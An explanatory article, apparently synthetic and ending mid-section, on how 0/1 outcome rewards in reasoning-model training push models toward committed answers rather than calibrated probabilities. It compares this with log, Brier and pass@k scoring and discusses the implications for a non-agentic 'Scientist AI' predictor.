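# How outcome-based reinforcement learning favours committed answers over hedged probabilities, and what this means for non-agentic world models

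## Two ways of paying a model for its answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers first pretrain the network to predict text that people have written, which produces a base model. They then adapt the base model to a purpose in post-training. Since 2024, a growing share of post-training has used problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

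Pretraining and outcome-based reinforcement learning score uncertainty differently. Pretraining gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and usually 0 otherwise, so a model gains nothing by reporting that it was unsure. Outcome rewards have driven the rapid progress of "reasoning models". The difference in scoring is a design problem for some researchers, who want to build AI systems that report honest probabilities and pursue no goals.

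### Pretraining and calibration

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program then looks up the token that really came next. The penalty, known as cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log p(true next token)

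With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a vast body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

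Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" in 60% of documents and with "coffee" in 40%. A model that put 99% on "tea" would have a slightly lower loss each time "tea" came and a much higher loss each time "coffee" did. The model minimizes its average loss by putting 60% on "tea" and 40% on "coffee". A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the true outcome into a score, and it is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The log score, which cross-entropy loss averages, is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

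A strictly proper score pushes a forecaster toward calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. They also argue that pretraining produces a weak form of calibration. They consider taking all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor, and rescaling everything so that the total is still 1. When the factor is 1, the slope of the loss equals, in size, the gap between the probability the model gives this group of texts and the group's share of real text. If there is a gap, training can still lower the loss by imitating a slightly different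 factor. The argument covers a single threshold and assumes a network flexible enough to imitate the rescaling.

Measurements also support this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that work, reprints OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model is well calibrated, but it is less so after reinforcement learning. This drop is weak evidence about outcome rewards, though, because GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied heavily on human ratings of its replies.

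Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but tells people nothing specific about the next day. A fuller ideal is the posterior, which is the set of probabilities we get by using Bayes' rule to update initial probabilities, called a prior, on the data. A posterior uses all the evidence, but it can still mislead if the prior or the data were poor.

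### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning treats each text the model writes as an action. The model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may write in reply to a prompt, and training shifts this distribution toward texts that earn more reward. In reasoning models, the text usually consists of a chain of thought, where the model works through the problem, followed by a final answer.

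A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference a chain of thought makes. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then fits each line to it. A reasoning model goes through the lines in its chain of thought, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and compares them with the clues. Its final answer is "a coffee bean", and the alternatives appear only in the chain of thought.

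OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced o1, the first widely known model of this type. On a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the training of a similar model in much more detail. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained almost entirely on outcome rewards.

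In each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each. A response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled. For mathematics problems, a rule-based program took the final answer from a marked box and compared it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

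The training algorithm then compared each response with its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 10 of the 16 responses are correct, and ignoring the format reward, the average is 0.625, each correct response gets about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The update makes every token of a correct response more probable and every token of a wrong one less probable, with some limits on the size of the change. If all 16 responses are correct, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Outcome training therefore concentrates on questions where the model's answers differ.

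The common name for the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that goes back to Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024. Several algorithms compete to do the updating. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats them as variations on one objective, raising the probability of tokens that lead to correct answers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes that objective as an expected reward:

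J(θ) = E[R(y)]

θ stands for the network's weights, y for a sampled response, and R(y) for its grade of 1 or 0. The expectation is over questions and the model's own samples, so J is the average grade and depends on nothing else about the responses.

R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew longer. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example solutions and a later stage that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Most commercial models mix rewards in a similar way, so evidence about a finished product doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. The method has become central to the field, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as a "load-bearing component" of frontier training. Reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad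 in 2025.

### A question at 60/40

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, and everything the model has learned and worked out so far supports A at 60% and B at 40%.

The 60% describes a class of questions that the model cannot tell apart. In 60% of them the answer corresponding to A is correct, and in 40% the other one is. Each individual question has one correct answer, which is already in the grader's file, so if A is correct, it is correct every time the question is asked. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that once the model has given an answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor short of information or computation can still be uncertain.

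A toy case from Kalai and colleagues illustrates such a class. An old-fashioned language model, which predicts each word from the two words before it, is given the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". But both prompts end in "out of", so the model must assign the same probabilities after both. If 60% of such prompts begin with "She", the calibrated forecast for every prompt is 60% "her" and 40% "his", even though each prompt has only one correct ending. A model that also used the first word would split the class in two and have no uncertainty left.

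### Three ways to hedge

Hedging means expressing uncertainty in the output. A model can do this by varying its answer from one sample to the next, by stating a probability, or by declining to give a single answer, whether it abstains or names several candidates. A 0/1 grader treats these differently, and describing outcome rewards as "punishing uncertainty" obscures those differences.

A model that varies its answer across samples receives the average reward of the answers it gives. On 60/40 questions, A receives 0.6 on average and B receives 0.4, so a model that gives each answer half the time averages 0.5. No mixture does better than answering A every time. Variety can help a user who collects many samples. For example, o1's score on the mathematics exam rose from 74% to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts. But the outcome reward is calculated for each attempt separately,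 so a response gets no credit for what it adds to a collection.

Outcome-based rewards usually don't grade a stated probability. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that extracts the model's boxed answer, checks it against the reference and returns 1 or 0. Adding "I am 60% sure" or "I am 95% sure" outside the box doesn't change the reward. The reward therefore leaves the stated probability untrained rather than penalising it. Damani and colleagues observe that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

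An abstention or a list of answers does worse, since it usually earns 0. On the 60/40 question, "I don't know" gets 0 where A would have averaged 0.6, and "A or B" also gets 0 because it doesn't match the reference, even though one of the two is certainly right. A vague answer usually earns 0 too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering a question about a date with "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". They also prove that abstaining is never the best choice if every abstention scores 0 and each question has some answer that would score 1. Whatever the model's evidence, at least one answer has some chance of being correct, and even a 2% chance gives a higher expected score than abstaining.

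Kalai and colleagues take their examples mostly from evaluation, where the same grading is common. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy. Developers use these scores to choose among models and methods, so the incentive also affects training, though more slowly than a reward that updates a model's weights directly.

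A model can lose one kind of hedge and keep others. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It never abstained, but asking more than once still revealed its uncertainty, because the dates varied.

### A predictor that should hedge

All this matters a good deal for Scientist AI, a design on which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it around a world model (a model of how the world is and works) that is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it should answer questions without choosing its answers to bring anything about. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from *The Case for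 Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, the organisation developing the design, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An ordinary language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which words come next, and likely words can form a false statement because people often write things that are false. The Predictor aims for the posterior but can only approximate it because computation is limited. A second part, the Explainer, can help by proposing intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, much as a chain of thought breaks a problem into steps. On the 60/40 question, the Predictor should return 0.6 for A, or a sharper probability if further work uncovers more.

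Outcome-trained reasoning models are the obvious source of skill for a non-agentic world model, and how safely it could draw on them depends on two questions. The first is whether the outcome reward removes hedging, so that a model whose evidence favours A over B by 60/40 answers A nearly every time. The second is whether the reward favours longer search before answering.

Committing to an answer and searching for a better one are separate behaviours. A model could commit to A at once, do no further work and receive an average reward of 0.6. It could also search at length and then report whatever uncertainty remained. Outcome rewards are also not the only rewards that favour search. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Both a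 0/1 grader and a proper scoring rule would have rewarded this extra work, because it moved probability onto the right number.

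## What each reward pays for a spread of probability

Suppose the model has used all the evidence it has on a question and has no more work to do. Let p_i be the probability of answer i given the evidence, and let q_i be the probability that the model's final answer is i. Different chains of thought can end in the same answer, so q_i is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in i. On the 60/40 question, p is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Training can change q but not p, and the q that maximizes expected reward depends on which reward is used.

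### The outcome reward is a straight line

The model gives answer i with probability q_i, and that answer earns 1 with probability p_i. The average reward is therefore

expected outcome reward = Σ p_i q_i

On the 60/40 question, the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2 q_A, which rises in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.6 as q_A goes from 0 to 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A adds 0.002, whether the model currently answers A 10% of the time or 98% of the time. The expected reward is therefore highest when q puts all its probability on A. A model that samples in proportion to its evidence averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a model that always answers A averages 0.60.

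The same formula applies to the linear score, which equals the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a friend who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports these probabilities honestly and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun, so she has a reason to lie.

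The outcome reward does not penalise variety itself. On the 60/40 question, sampling in proportion earns less than always answering A only because B is less likely to be correct. If the evidence were 51/49, sampling in proportion would earn 0.5002 on average and always answering A would earn 0.51, while at 50/50 every mixture would earn the same. Even a small difference in reward is enough for an algorithm that climbs toward higher reward to follow, and there is a difference whenever one answer is more likely than the rest.

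### The log and Brier scores peak at the evidence

The expected log score is Σ p_i log q_i. If the model shifts a small amount of probability from B to A, the score gains p_A/q_A per unit shifted and loses p_B/q_B. The gain and loss are equal for every pair of answers only when q is proportional to p, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that means q = p.

The Brier score, written so that higher is better, pays 2q_i − Σ q_j² when i is the correct answer. (This is 1 minus the squared distance between the report and the outcome. Neyman's version is lower by 1, which makes no difference to the best report.) Its expected value is

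2 Σ p_i q_i − Σ q_j² = Σ p_i² − Σ (q_i − p_i)²

On the right, the first sum doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. On the left, the Brier score is twice the outcome reward minus Σ q_j², a penalty for concentrating probability. The penalty is 1 for a committed answer and 0.5 for an even split between two answers. The outcome reward has no such penalty.

For the 60/40 question, the three work out as follows.

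| Probability on A | Outcome reward | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.778 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 0.216 | −1.848 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −∞ |

The columns use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. The two 0.52s match because both formulas reduce to Σ p_i² when q = p. The log and Brier scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme probabilities. The lowest possible Brier score is −1, for complete confidence in a wrong answer. The log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores −∞, which later forecasts can't offset.

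### Why a proper score needs a curve

The mathematician Leonard Savage found a way to picture every strictly proper score. Neyman's account of it is easiest to follow for a question with two answers, A and B. The graph plots an honest forecaster's average score against the probability they give to A. For the Brier score, the curve is a U with height 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. The tangent to the U at 0.6 gives the scores for reporting 0.6. Its height at the right end is the score if A is correct, 0.68, and its height at the left end is the score if B is correct, 0.28.

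A forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.6 expects a score of 0.60, the height at 0.8 of the line that touches the U at 0.6. Reporting 0.8 would give an expected score of 0.68, the height of the U itself. A curve that bends upward everywhere lies above each line that touches it, except at the point of contact, so an honest report always has the highest expected score. The vertical gap, here 0.08, is the expected loss in score from misreporting. Conversely, any curve of this kind yields a strictly proper score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) states the general theorem, which requires a strictly convex function, meaning one that bends upward with no straight stretches.

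Under the outcome reward, the highest expected reward a model can get is the larger of p_A and p_B. Plotted in the same way, this is a V with its point at 0.5. The sides of the V are straight, so the line for the expected reward of answering A touches it at every belief from 50% to 100%. A model that is 51% confident in A therefore has the same best response as one that is 99% confident, and its answer shows only which side of 0.5 its evidence falls on.

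The theory assumes that the forecaster has a single probability in mind. Singh and colleagues show that if the evidence supports only a range, such as 50% to 70%, no score can reliably elicit that range unless the forecaster also learns something about how the decision-maker will use it.

### Turning an outcome reward into a Brier score

Subtracting the probability that the model gave to its own answer from the 0/1 reward makes the reward favour honest probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) sets out the algebra for a model that chooses among listed options. If A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%, the average reward is 0.6 − q_A for answering A and 0.4 − q_B for answering B, where q_A and q_B are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If the model currently answers A 90% of the time, A averages −0.3 and B averages +0.3, so training moves probability back toward B. At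 60/40 both averages are zero, and training stops moving probability between them. The derivation depends on the training algorithm treating the subtracted probability as a fixed number, which standard policy-gradient methods do with any reward.

*SanSi* (2026) reports an experiment with this reward and says the ordinary 0/1 version "trains the answer, not the probability". Over three runs, accuracy was between 71.6% and 71.7%, against 71.3% to 72.6% for training directly on the known labels. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower in every run (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100). This is decent evidence that the corrected reward works, but little evidence of how much damage the uncorrected one does, because the comparison was with supervised training. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that a plain 0/1 reward will produce overconfidence, but only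 from the formula.

A reasoning model can't easily look up q_i, since that would mean adding up every chain of thought that leads to i. Samples can stand in for it. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that Σ q_j² is just the probability that two independent samples agree. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses this to build a reward that pays for samples that match the outcome and charges for samples that repeat each other. With two samples, the rule is short:

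- The pair earns 1 if at least one of the answers is correct.
- It earns −1 if both are the same wrong answer.
- It earns 0 if they are two different wrong answers.

On the 60/40 question, a model that always answers A gets a reward of 1 six times in ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.20. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.52. These averages equal the Brier values in the table, even though the grader receives only the model's answers and not its probabilities.

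### Paying for "I don't know"

Graders can also pay for hedging by charging for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of the question, that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1−t), where t is a stated confidence threshold. If the model's best answer is correct with probability c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

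which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula), and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the rule is the ordinary outcome reward.

On the 60/40 question with t = 0.5, answering A has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With t = 0.75, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Human exams have used similar penalties. The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues list India's engineering entrance exam among those with the same practice. They add the threshold to the instructions. Without a stated threshold, no single behaviour is best under every penalty, because a cautious model does better under some and a bold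 model does better under others.

A single threshold t rewards a model only for knowing whether its confidence is above or below t, and a model that does answer still does best by committing to A. Suppose instead that the grader picks t at random between 0 and 1, gives 1 − t for a correct answer and deducts t for a mistake, so that answering still breaks even at confidence t. A model with probability c of being correct that answers whenever t is below some cutoff r then scores cr − r²/2 on average. This equals half of c² − (r − c)², which has the same shape as the Brier score and is highest at r = c. A model trained on randomly varied thresholds would therefore have to act as though it knew c, even if it never stated a number. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration" and suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

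Stating the threshold in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low. With no threshold in the instructions, it behaved as if the threshold were about 39%. When the instructions gave one, the model abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. An increase of one percentage point in confidence offset an increase of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

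### Paying for the best of several attempts

Another change is to sample k answers and give the reward if any of them is correct. Researchers call the resulting success rate pass@k. If i is the correct answer, all k attempts miss with probability (1 − q_i)^k, so the expected reward is

Σ p_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^k]

With k = 1, pass@k is the outcome reward. With k = 2 on the 60/40 question, always answering A scores 0.60, because a second copy of the same answer adds nothing. An even split scores 0.75, and sampling 60/40 scores 0.76, the maximum. With only two possible answers, two samples can both miss only by repeating the wrong answer. In that case pass@2 gives 0 and the two-sample Brier reward gives −1, while both give 1 in every other case. They are therefore the same reward on different scales, and the best q equals p exactly.

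*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which one of two options gives a reward with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%. With one draw, the best policy always chooses the 75% option. With two or more, it chooses each option some of the time, and the split becomes more even as the number of draws grows.

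Because of this drift toward evenness, pass@k does not generally produce honest probabilities. For two answers, the best ratio q_A/q_B is (p_A/p_B)^(1/(k − 1)). On the 60/40 question, the best split is 55/45 for k = 3 and 53/47 for k = 5, so the reward favours hedging more than the evidence warrants.

With three or more possible answers, the q that maximises pass@k no longer matches the honest forecast, even at k = 2. For the forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, the q with the highest pass@2 is about 78% sun, 22% cloud and no rain. It scores 0.744, while the honest forecast scores 0.728. The two-sample Brier reward is higher for two different wrong answers than for the same wrong answer given twice, which would have kept some probability on rain. Pass@2 gives 0 in both cases, so it lacks that incentive.

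No other choice of k solves this. As *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, pass@k with a 0/1 grader depends on the model only through its probability of success. Neyman cites a proof that the log score is the only proper score that looks at nothing but the probability of the true answer, apart from changes of scale. (With two answers the restriction has no force, since one probability fixes the other.)

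All the values of k together do produce the log score. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the standard series

log q = −[(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − q)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so raising the log score amounts to raising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on without end. The ordinary outcome reward includes only the first term. The paper also shows that a small change to the training program includes more of them. If 2 of 16 sampled responses are correct, the basic method adds up the updates for those two and divides by 16, while the new method divides by 2. On average, the new method optimizes the first 16 terms of the series. Taking more samples per question therefore brings its objective closer to the log score, whereas in ordinary training it only reduces the noise.

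### What happens when developers train on pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained two open models on mathematics problems with different values of k. Gemma 2 9B solved 22.2% of test problems with one attempt and 42.6% with sixteen when trained on single attempts, compared with 20.7% and 48.4% when trained with k = 8. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 51.2% to 48.6% with one attempt and rose from 56.8% to 61.9% with sixteen. Both models became slightly less accurate on single attempts but solved more problems with sixteen, as the formula predicts. This loss may be avoidable. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied pass@k training to a model that had already had ordinary outcome training. The model then solved more problems over several attempts,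 with no loss on single attempts.

These gains could come from training that puts more weight on hard problems, without the model becoming more willing to spread its probability when it is unsure. Mathematics problems have fixed answers, and if a model can work out which answer is correct, putting all its probability there maximizes pass@k for every k. Nishimori and colleagues make the same point about options with known payoffs. In that situation, k changes which problems training emphasises. The slope of pass@k against a success probability s is k(1 − s)^(k−1). With k = 4, that is about 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove a matching result for training that also penalises drift from the starting model: the best policy for pass@k is the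 one that ordinary outcome training would reach if each problem's reward were multiplied by this slope, calculated at the final success rate.

### Naming several answers at once

The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, which can waste tries by repeating an answer. A model that chooses its answers jointly can avoid repeats. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) defines its version of pass@k to allow any joint distribution over the k answers. For the weather forecast, naming both sun and cloud succeeds 90% of the time, compared with at most 74% for two independent attempts. On the 60/40 question, naming both A and B always succeeds.

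In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to do this. The model wrote one chain of thought, listed several distinct answers and received a point for each correct one. On a medical dataset where the symptoms can fit several diagnoses, it listed three. Its answers scored 0.79 on coverage, a measure of how many correct diagnoses the set contained, while three separate samples from a model with ordinary outcome training scored 0.62. The three-answer response also used fewer tokens, 677 against 1,191 for the three samples.

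However, the first diagnosis was less accurate, at 0.42 compared with 0.50 for the ordinary model. The request for several diagnoses explains part of this result. When Puri and colleagues asked the ordinary model for three diagnoses, its coverage rose to 0.67 and its first-answer accuracy fell to the same 0.42. So outcome training had not erased the alternatives, and a different prompt recovered many of them. On questions with a single correct answer and some of the relevant text removed, coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.27 with no loss in first-answer accuracy.

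A list of answers still doesn't show how likely each one is. A model allowed two answers scores best by giving the two most likely, whether their probabilities are 60/40 or 99/1. Puri and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the model gives a confidence for each answer and a Brier term scores those confidences.

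## How a predictor hedges when it cannot compute the answer

Under a proper score, a model does best by reporting its own probability, which depends on both its evidence and how much computation it has done. For example, the definition of pi fixes its billionth decimal digit, and a computer can calculate it, but a model that has not done the calculation may have no better forecast than 10% for each of the ten digits. This is computational uncertainty, which concerns something the data already settle and which enough computation would remove.

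### The digits of a product

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model that has to answer at once gets a single pass through those layers. A chain of thought adds a pass for each new token, and the tokens carry intermediate results forward. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on a single pass that hold however the model is trained. Once the input is too large for the network's depth, accuracy falls to a ceiling that only a chain of many steps, each building on earlier ones, can raise.

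The product 738,214 × 562,907 ends in 8, because its last digit depends only on 4 × 7 = 28. The leading digits, 7 and 5, put the product between 350 and 480 billion, so it starts with a 3 or a 4. If the other digits could be anything, the probability is about 66% for a 4 and 34% for a 3. The first two digits of each number narrow the range to between 408.8 and 421.8 billion, so the product must start with a 4. The hundred-thousands digit is much harder to compute, because changing any of the twelve digits can change it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) predicts, from a theorem about such sensitive digits, that a transformer without a chain of thought will have difficulty with products but not with sums.

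A network that can't combine the twelve digits in one pass should give each possible digit about 10%. Suppose training includes many such products, and each digit is correct in a tenth of them. A forecast of 10% for every digit has an average log loss of 2.30. Putting 99% on one digit and splitting the rest evenly raises the loss to about 6.1, and putting 19% on one digit and 9% on each of the others raises it to 2.33. Changing the favourite from product to product doesn't help unless the changes track the correct answer. Putting 100% on the correct digit would lower the loss, but the network can't do the computation needed to identify that digit every time.

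Under an outcome reward, computational uncertainty has the same effect as any other kind. A model that can determine only the 66/34 split for the leading digit still gets the most reward on average by always answering 4.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) splits expected log loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the answer, the uncertainty that remains when a forecaster uses the available information perfectly. The other is a penalty for the difference between the forecast and the perfect one. The two factors determine a product completely, so the entropy is zero and the penalty is the whole loss of 2.30. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) uses the name "V-entropy gap" for the part of the loss that even the best predictor in a limited class V cannot avoid.

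Adding layers or working space enlarges the class of predictors without removing any, so the lowest possible loss cannot rise. If a deeper network could rule out half the digits, it would put 20% on each of the other five and lower its loss to 1.61. When a predictor's probabilities match the frequencies, its average loss equals the average entropy of its forecasts, so a lower loss means more concentrated forecasts. With enough computation, the predictor puts all its probability on a single digit.

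### Probabilities for undecided mathematics

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian's posterior must assign it the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that cannot calculate everything. They imagine a market where each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price serves as the statement's probability. A slow process proves theorems day by day. The traders are programs that can use past and current prices, and each one's running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days (polynomial time).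 The prices meet the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose that each day the market lists a share in a new statement of the form "this very remote digit of pi is a 7", and always prices it at 15 cents. A trader could sell each share for 15 cents and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. Only a price near 10 cents removes this opportunity. By the general theorem, if a fraction p of a series of statements is true and no efficient method can pick out a subset that is true more or less often, the price of each new statement approaches p. Once a particular digit's value is proved, the price of its share moves to $0 or $1.

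Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of calibration. Among statements priced near 80 cents, the share that is true settles near 80%, if it settles at all. In their example where it doesn't settle, statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a cluster are true if one remote digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but a billion consecutive statements may turn out to be true. The prices would then look badly calibrated, although no efficient method could have done better. The same problem can affect tests of language models if many of the questions depend on one unknown fact.

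The paper includes an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines traders from a growing list that eventually includes every possible efficient trader, giving each a budget and less weight to those further down the list. It then finds prices at which the combination can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so the total gain stays below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "ultimately impractical". The guarantees hold only in the long run, and no program can calculate in advance how long the prices of provable statements will take to approach $1, because such a program could also decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible. The algorithm also does not choose which calculation to do next. It shows that a program can assign sensible probabilities to undecided mathematical statements, but gives no reason to think that an ordinary trained network does.

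### Randomness that depends on the observer

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how limited computation affects uncertainty in trained networks. It defines time-bounded entropy as the expected log loss of the best program that runs within a time limit, where "best" accounts for both the program's loss and its length. The paper applies this to pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If a generator turns 128 random bits into a million, the ordinary entropy of the output is 128 bits, but nearly all of the million bits are unpredictable to an observer limited to polynomial time. The result assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

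Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a cellular automaton after 48 steps, given its starting state. The automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models soon learned to predict the result under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns. Their loss fell slowly under rule 54, and they made no progress under rule 30. All three rules are short and deterministic, so none of the remaining loss came from randomness in the automaton.

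In another experiment, models predicted four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. The loss for the whole row fell to one bit per hidden cell, but no lower. That remaining loss reflects missing evidence, because the visible cells don't determine the hidden ones. Any loss above that level was computational, and removing it took exponentially more compute as the number of hidden cells grew. This fits a strategy of trying every possible combination of values for the hidden cells and discarding those that conflict with the cells already seen.

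Working space helps only if the model has enough computation to use it. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the intermediate rows first. They scored each model by its loss plus the length of its description. The direct models scored better when computation was limited, but past a threshold the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to simulate the rule.

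Limited computation also makes it hard to keep probabilities consistent. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be very hard. Bayes' rule links the forecasts in the two directions, so a fast model that predicts products well would also have to be good at factoring to stay consistent. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that if one-way functions of this kind exist, no polynomial-time model that fits one in the easy direction can satisfy Bayes' rule. Any efficient Predictor that aims for the posterior, including the one in Scientist AI, faces the same obstacle.

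### Sampling and grouping answers

Competition mathematics can test whether ordinary pretraining produces accurate hedging about answers that a model cannot work out in time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on these problems, along with easier mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

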